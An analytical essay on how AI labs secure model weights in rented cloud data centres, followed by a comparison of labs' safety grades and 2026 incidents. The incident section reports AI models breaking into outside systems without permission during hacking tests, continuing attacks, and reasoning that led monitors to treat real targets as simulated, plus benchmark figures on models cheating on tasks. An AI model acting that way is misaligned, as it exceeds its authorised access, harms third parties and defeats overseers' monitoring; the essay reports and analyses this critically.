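OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so the weights of their best models are in buildings that other companies own and guard. Those companies' guards, technicians and administrators do part of the labs' security work, although no lab counts them as staff. Anthropic could not easily have replaced them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that 5.2% of its employees work in security and closely related roles, which is about 70 people if the company grew steadily that year. Staffing one guard post day and night takes about five people, so all 70 working only as guards could have covered 14 posts.

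In return for this help, a lab has to trust companies that build competing models.

### Where the weights are

During training, software spreads the weights over the memory of thousands of chips and changes them at every step. It regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The lab stores the finished weights and copies them to each data centre that will run the model for customers, so dozens of data centres may each hold a full copy of a popular model. Researchers have sometimes kept weights on their own machines, even laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expected labs to stop doing so.

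A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Encryption protects weights in storage and on the way to another data centre, because the thief would also need the key. Weights in use are harder to protect, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them.

Who controls each layer depends mostly on who runs the model:

| Layer | A lab's own training, storage and direct sales | Claude sold through Amazon's Bedrock | Gemini at Google |
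|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | Cloud provider | Amazon | Google |
| Host software, which runs the physical machines | Cloud provider | Amazon | Google |
| Accounts | The lab | Amazon | Google |
| Encryption keys | Usually the lab, often through the provider's key service | Not public | Google |

### How cloud companies divide security duties

Cloud companies usually divide security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The provider secures the buildings, hardware and host software, and the customer secures what it puts on them, including its passwords, keys and permissions. For example, a hospital is at fault if it gives every nurse the administrator's password to its patient records, but the provider is at fault if a burglar steals the disks.

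This division of work suits a lab less well than a hospital. Amazon doesn't run a rival hospital, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all learn something valuable from Claude's weights. The lab also can't easily check whether the provider is doing its half. If someone steals the weights, the lab can't recover by changing its passwords, because the thief still has a working model.

Under the 2025 terms for Bedrock, Amazon ran Claude in accounts that Anthropic couldn't enter, so Amazon took on the customer's share of the duties as well as its own. Anthropic said that year that such partners had to have equivalent controls, including access logs, protections against insiders, and approval before anyone could reach a deployed model. It doesn't appear to have published how it checks that they do.

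### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
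| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

*Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates which attackers could manage each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a co-author's security firm. Its security scale applies to every place that holds the weights, so a lab with well-secured offices and a poorly secured data centre is rated at the data centre's level.

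No lab seems to have published an independent assessment of its security level. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said current levels aren't public and could offer only a personal estimate. Developers mostly publish targets. Anthropic's 2025 protections aimed to stop organised criminals, as SL3 does, but not insiders with the best access. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework calls for measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, which also resembles SL3.

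The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. For models that could help develop these weapons, the company promises protections at least as strong as those of 2025, applied to more kinds of use.

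SL5 is further off. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach it, which suggests that no company had done so. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026.

### Three ways to protect weights in someone else's building

Confidential computing tries to let a lab use a machine without trusting the people who run it. In general it works like this:

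1. The lab encrypts the weights and keeps the key.
2. When the rented machine starts, a chip measures the software on it and signs the result with a secret built in at the factory.
3. The lab's key server checks the signature and the measurement. If somebody has altered the software, it doesn't release the key.
4. If the check succeeds, the machine decrypts the weights only inside protected memory, which the provider's administrators can't read.

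The lab still has to trust the chip's designer. If the lab uses Nvidia processors in an Amazon data center, the designer is at least a different company from the cloud provider. But Amazon designs its own Trainium chips and Google its own tensor processing units (TPUs), so a lab using those would rely on the provider's hardware to protect it from the provider.

A second control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because weights are enormous and a chatbot's answers are tiny. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a cluster normally sends out 32 million bits of text a second. A thief who tries to hide by adding only 10% to that traffic would need:

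8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 3,200,000 = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

On an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, the same theft would take 13 minutes. In 2025, Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to finish before being noticed. It said it might eventually have to put weights on networks with no outside connection.

The third control is two-person approval. An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason, and get temporary permission from a second person. This stops a single bribed or careless employee, but not a data-centre technician, who doesn't use Anthropic's approval system. Limiting network traffic won't stop the technician from walking out with hardware either. Of the three controls, only confidential computing directly addresses the risk from the provider's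 own staff, so labs that rent their machines need it more than labs that own them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

In May 2025, Anthropic said its model weights would be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and about ten other groups with comparable resources. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it also excluded all "sophisticated insiders", having previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised.

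Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the remaining promise was still more than Anthropic could keep. In November 2025, Habryka set out the argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. It has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Those companies' data centres hold Claude's weights.
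3. If a senior executive approved, a team at one of the companies could get unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering the access logs.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic was breaking its promise even if nobody ever tried to steal anything. Habryka put the chance of an attempt over the following year at around 6%, but he objected because he thought Anthropic should follow its policy as written.

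Anthropic's staff mostly disputed the first premise. Jason Clinton, by then the deputy head of security, replied that the protections covered every cloud environment, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. When Habryka asked whether this included an attack approved by an executive, Clinton pointed to the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy didn't cover such an attack, and read "insider" as including people who work for a partner company.

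The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Read broadly, that could cover anyone at Amazon who can log in to the relevant machines. Habryka guessed that the exclusion would then apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He doubted that the partners had thousands of such people, and wasn't sure why the text was worded differently.

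Habryka has the stronger argument here. If "sophisticated insider" is read broadly, most of Anthropic's promise no longer applies to cloud providers. Under Karnofsky's narrower reading, a data-centre manager with no authorised access isn't a sophisticated insider and so isn't excluded, which brings back the problem unless the third or fourth premise is false. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but said he wasn't confident.

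The second premise is inferred from where Claude was sold. The inference is sound for Amazon, which, according to Mint's *Explained*, has a data-centre campus dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. But it is doubtful for Microsoft, because when Microsoft began selling Claude that month, Anthropic ran the model on its own systems.

The fourth premise is the hardest to judge. One commenter said that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that people who can take a machine apart have a long record of defeating such protections. He also cited a paper in which Anthropic describes what data centres would need, and said most of it wasn't yet standard practice. Both could be right, since a design can be very good at stopping administrators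 and still fail against someone with the tools and time to tamper with the hardware.

Max Hodak, an entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought the scenario absurd because the theft would be a felony and would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka asked him to imagine that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that the theft made this 10% more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was 10%. If the first 10% means percentage points, the expected gain is 3% of the company's value, so the theft would pay only if getting caught cost less than 30% of it. The executives would also risk prison, which makes the theft look like a bad bet for them even in Habryka's example.

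Outsiders can't settle the matter without facts that neither side published. These include which sites hold the weights, whether each kind of chip encrypts them while in use, who holds the keys, how many of the providers' employees have access, and whether Anthropic can inspect the providers' logs.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy makes the dispute less pressing but doesn't resolve it. The company promises to maintain or improve its 2025 protections, but says the specifics may change. For models that could help amateurs make known weapons, the policy now recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that they are protected against "opportunistic theft". An operation approved by a rival's executives would not be opportunistic. The main text doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's employees count as insiders. Under the policy's standard for automated AI research, companies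 bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. That would cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft if such a regime existed.

### More suppliers and more places to defend

Anthropic has spread its computing over many companies, partly so that no single one can cut it off. The main commitments, from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* and, for SpaceX's total, UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, are:

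| Supplier | Commitment | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Largely 90 days' notice |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion to April 2036 | Only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion from November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a material breach by Microsoft |
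| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | Not reported |

These add up to about $554 billion, and no supplier accounts for more than 30%. But Broadcom helps design Google's TPUs, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). If Broadcom's leases are for TPUs, as seems likely, about half of the money is for Google's chips or cloud.

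The contracts that are hardest for Anthropic to leave may also be the safest for it. Amazon can't easily drop Anthropic, which has promised to pay it until 2036. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side could leave the first SpaceX contract, worth $1.25 billion a month, with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave if it no longer needs the chips, but Elon Musk, whose company also builds the rival Grok models, can end the contract just as quickly.

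Adding cloud suppliers makes theft of a lab's model weights more likely, but it also makes the lab less dependent on any one supplier. As an invented example, suppose a lab copies a model to five suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance a year of letting somebody steal it. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single supplier. If one of the five is careless and has a 5% chance, the total rises to 8.7%. But if the lab splits its computing equally among the five, losing one supplier removes only a fifth of it instead of all of it.

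More copies also weaken the limits on outgoing data. A thief who got into five sites could take a fifth of the file from each, cutting the 29 days to about six. Each kind of chip also needs its own tested protections, and Anthropic uses Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

A lab can avoid some of this by keeping an unreleased model with one well-protected supplier and sending only older models to the rest. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said whether it does this.

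Anthropic has another plan, called Anthropic Direct, to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. Partners will provide the buildings and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity inside, according to UA.News. This could remove the rival executive from Habryka's scenario. But Anthropic would also lose Amazon's long experience of guarding data centres, and would have to do more of that work itself or find a partner that does it equally well. Its own security department would therefore become more important.

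OpenAI has made similar choices. By October 2025 it had agreed to a five-year, $300 billion deal with Oracle and to deals for six gigawatts of computing with AMD and ten with Nvidia, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). These add to its older dependence on Microsoft, and it can now also sell its models through other clouds. Chip makers matter less to the security of the model weights than data-centre operators do, because Nvidia can sell OpenAI processors without being near the weights, while Oracle's staff work in the data centres. Like Anthropic, OpenAI hasn't said publicly how its encryption and approval rules apply to its suppliers' employees.

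### Whether owning the infrastructure helps

Google designs its chips with Broadcom's help, runs its own data centres and employs their guards. It does not have to store Gemini's weights in another AI developer's buildings, and it can inspect its own logs and cameras without negotiating a contract. The attack that Habryka described makes little sense at Google, because the company already owns Gemini and its executives have no need to steal it.

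Alphabet still faces risk from other insiders. It had more than 180,000 employees at the end of 2024, and Anthropic has about 5,300. Almost none of Alphabet's employees can reach its model weights, but even one in a thousand would be 180 people. If 2% of Anthropic's employees could reach Claude's weights, that would be 106 people, before counting anyone at its suppliers. Both shares are hypothetical, and the real comparison depends on how strictly each company limits access. Google's AI division also shares some systems, such as logins, with other products, which adds to the risk.

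A large workforce is probably a bigger risk to research secrets than to model weights. Limits on outgoing data don't stop a thief who can remember the idea. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a training method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge.

Nobody has shown publicly that owning the infrastructure makes model weights more secure. Microsoft owned its data centres and still suffered the 2023 email break-in. Google also rents computing to Anthropic, so some copies of Claude may have much the same physical security as Gemini. In that case, ownership would mainly affect who controls access to the weights and which executives could pose a risk to the lab.

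An outside team could compare the security of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic directly by attacking each with the same resources, such as the $1 million and ten people of an SL3 operation, and including their suppliers' data centres as targets. The companies could publish which level they withstood and keep the details private. Anthropic and OpenAI already pay outsiders to attack their systems, but neither has published results that could be compared with Google's.

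## Whether company structure shows in incidents and outside grades

The public record doesn't show that the large companies' models cause fewer serious incidents or earn better marks from outside assessors, as we would expect if their extra staff made frontier models much safer. OpenAI and Anthropic score slightly higher than Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the two main sets of grades, but companies can raise their grades in both by publishing what they do. The incidents of 2026 are even harder to compare, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

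### Break-ins by AI models in 2026

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' systems without permission in 2026, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Another case reportedly involved OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal, and another involved Meta. A Google model also reportedly got into three companies' systems during a test by the security firm Irregular. The table covers only the Hugging Face attack and four Claude cases, so it can't show whether Google or Meta noticed intrusions faster than OpenAI and Anthropic did. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage. Most of the Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later assessment by the company.

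| Case | When it happened | When the lab knew | How the public learned | What the lab changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | Paused some training and extended its monitoring |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Earliest in April | 23–24 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | Stopped cyber tests, then resumed them with more monitoring and new rules for outside testers |
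| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | Anthropic announced it on 9 September | Searched far more records and added tests before release |

OpenAI learned of its case in about a week, while Anthropic took about three months to find the April case and at least six to find the January one. But OpenAI had help from Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack and made it public. Anthropic published its cases six days after finding them. They might otherwise have stayed secret, because the two organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

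Anthropic searched for break-ins only after OpenAI's announcement. Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The January case supports this criticism, since Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it while gathering records for an outside review by METR.

Publishing quickly also led Anthropic to give too favourable an account. In July it said the break-ins were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and took some comfort that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When it reran parts of the newest model's test, the model usually continued the attack, so the earlier stop may have been luck.

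In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after these incidents.

Both labs also changed their staffing and monitoring, but new monitoring doesn't guarantee that the next case will be found sooner. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. But one set of monitors that checks records afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 case among the first three incidents, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

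### Why the cases don't give a rate

A fair comparison would divide each company's break-ins by the number of chances its models had to break in. Only Anthropic's accounts include the figures needed to try this, and they produce very different rates. Its first review found break-ins in six of about 141,000 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. Its later search covered about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found seven such runs in all, or one in 69 million.

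Neither number can be compared with OpenAI's single attack on Hugging Face. Counting cases would also give a break-in by one copy of Claude the same weight as an attack that, according to METR's August report, about 700 OpenAI agents joined.

Companies that search harder for incidents will tend to look worse. Suppose two companies' models each break into a real system about once in every 20,000 tests. The first company runs 100,000 tests, reviews them all and finds about five break-ins. The second runs 20,000 and reviews a tenth of them, so it will probably find none. A table of known cases would make the second company look safer, although its models are equally dangerous and its staff know less about them.

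The lack of a publicly known case at Microsoft or Amazon is therefore weak evidence in their favour. They may have better containment, but they may also run fewer tests of this kind or review fewer of the results.

The cases aren't independent either. The same outside partner built all four of the tests in which Anthropic found break-ins, and Anthropic names Irregular as the partner in the first three. In each, the test environment had internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Google case also happened in a test by Irregular, and a contractor that works for several developers can make a similar mistake for all of them. These cases may reflect how the industry supervises its contractors more than they reflect any company's structure.

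Still, a large company should be good at supervising contractors. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran would have helped. Both are ordinary security work that Google has done for decades. If Google's case had a similar cause, it would be some evidence that a large security department doesn't automatically protect an AI division's tests.

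### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, but leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

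| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score, out of 4.3 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Google DeepMind came third overall, but its grade in risk assessment matched those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It was furthest behind Anthropic in governance. The institute said it was unclear which body inside Google could stop a release independently of the executives. It criticized OpenAI for a similar problem, because OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, so this weakness isn't limited to large companies.

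The letter grades make small changes look important. Since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI's overall grade has fallen from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the boundary. Google's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C.

The index rewards disclosure in two ways. Ten of the 37 indicators are explicitly about information sharing, and the evidence for the others comes from public material and a voluntary survey. The four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They might have scored badly anyway, since a company that does little safety work has less reason to answer, but the experts also had less evidence to grade them on. The Future of Life Institute (2025) attributed the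 gap between the leaders and the stragglers in its previous edition partly to limited disclosure.

A company can get a high grade despite serious failures that nobody has discovered yet. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's grading, for which evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026. At least two of Anthropic's break-ins had already happened by then, but the company didn't know about them.

### The White House commitments

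*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, that made eight promises about AI to the American government, most of them in 2023. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

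| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% |
| Red teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Model weight security | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

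OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 24.5 points out of 30, and the three large companies averaged 21.7. Red teaming and information sharing account for nearly all of this difference, because the two labs' smaller leads and deficits in other areas almost cancel out. The labs documented red teaming for every listed risk, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. Only they got the point for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

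The large companies did better on research into societal risks and on using AI for problems such as climate change and disease. Google was one of only two companies to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, partly because it included the team's assessments in its pre-launch checks. These results suggest that the labs were ahead on the newest risks and the large companies on broader ones.

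Weight security is the best example of how the scores can mislead. Its score rests on three indicators, so one document can change it by 33 percentage points. Google got a point for limiting access to the weights but none for its security practices or an insider-threat programme, though it would be surprising if Google had no such programme. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have good reasons to keep such details secret, and that a score of zero may simply mean they found no suitable document.

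The study also gives two averages for weight security across all 16 companies, 17% and 23%, because it lists Palantir at 0% in the text and 100% in the tables. This doesn't affect the five companies compared here, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences.

The labs lead the large companies by less than three points, a small gap given how often the scorers disagreed. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and disagreed on 24% of them, or about seven per company, before the whole team settled on a final score.

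### Independent tests of the models

Testing how models behave avoids much of the problem with disclosure. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has launched a public tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. How the models rank depends on the risk being tested. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for not cheating on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two Claude models 4.1%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. The comparison may be harsh on Google because Flash is its smaller, faster line of models.

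Google did best at resisting instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Google's long experience of filtering hostile email and web pages might have helped, but the result doesn't show who did the work. The account of the tracker mentions no model from Microsoft or Amazon.

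### Differences between and within the groups

The gap between the two kinds of company is about the same size as the differences inside them:

| Measure | OpenAI and Anthropic | Large companies | Gap | Widest spread inside a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 81.7% | 72.2% | 9.4 points | 10 points |
| Weight security in the same study | 66.7% | 44.4% | 22.2 points | 33.3 points |
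| AI Safety Index | 2.47 | 2.01 (Google only) | 0.46 | 0.38 |

In the index, the gap is slightly larger than the difference between the two labs, but one group contains only one company, so its spread can't be measured. When more companies are included, the large companies are barely ahead. Google, Meta and Alibaba average 1.40, while five standalone labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 1.32, with scores from 0.33 to 2.66. The large companies fall behind if xAI is counted among them because SpaceX owns it.

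The White House study gives a similar result. If Meta and Apple are counted with the large companies, and the smaller developers Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI with the labs, the large companies lead by 59% to 56%. Other standalone labs do much worse, so OpenAI and Anthropic may score well because of something particular to them. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It gave Alibaba a D- overall, even though it credited the company with using both its model team and its company-wide security team, the arrangement that should favour a large company.

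Scores on the White House commitments track membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, more closely than they track company structure. The forum's six members at the time, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes guidance that may help members meet such commitments. But companies that already did the work the commitments call for were probably more likely to join, and several non-members, such as Salesforce and Adobe, had less need to do it because they weren't building frontier models.

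Reputation probably explains some of the labs' lead too. OpenAI and Anthropic have presented themselves as safety-minded from the start, so they have more reason to publish detailed accounts of their tests. Amazon earns most of its money elsewhere and may see little benefit in publicly describing its insider-threat programme. In both studies, a company that protects its models well but says little about it can score below one with weaker protection and full documentation.
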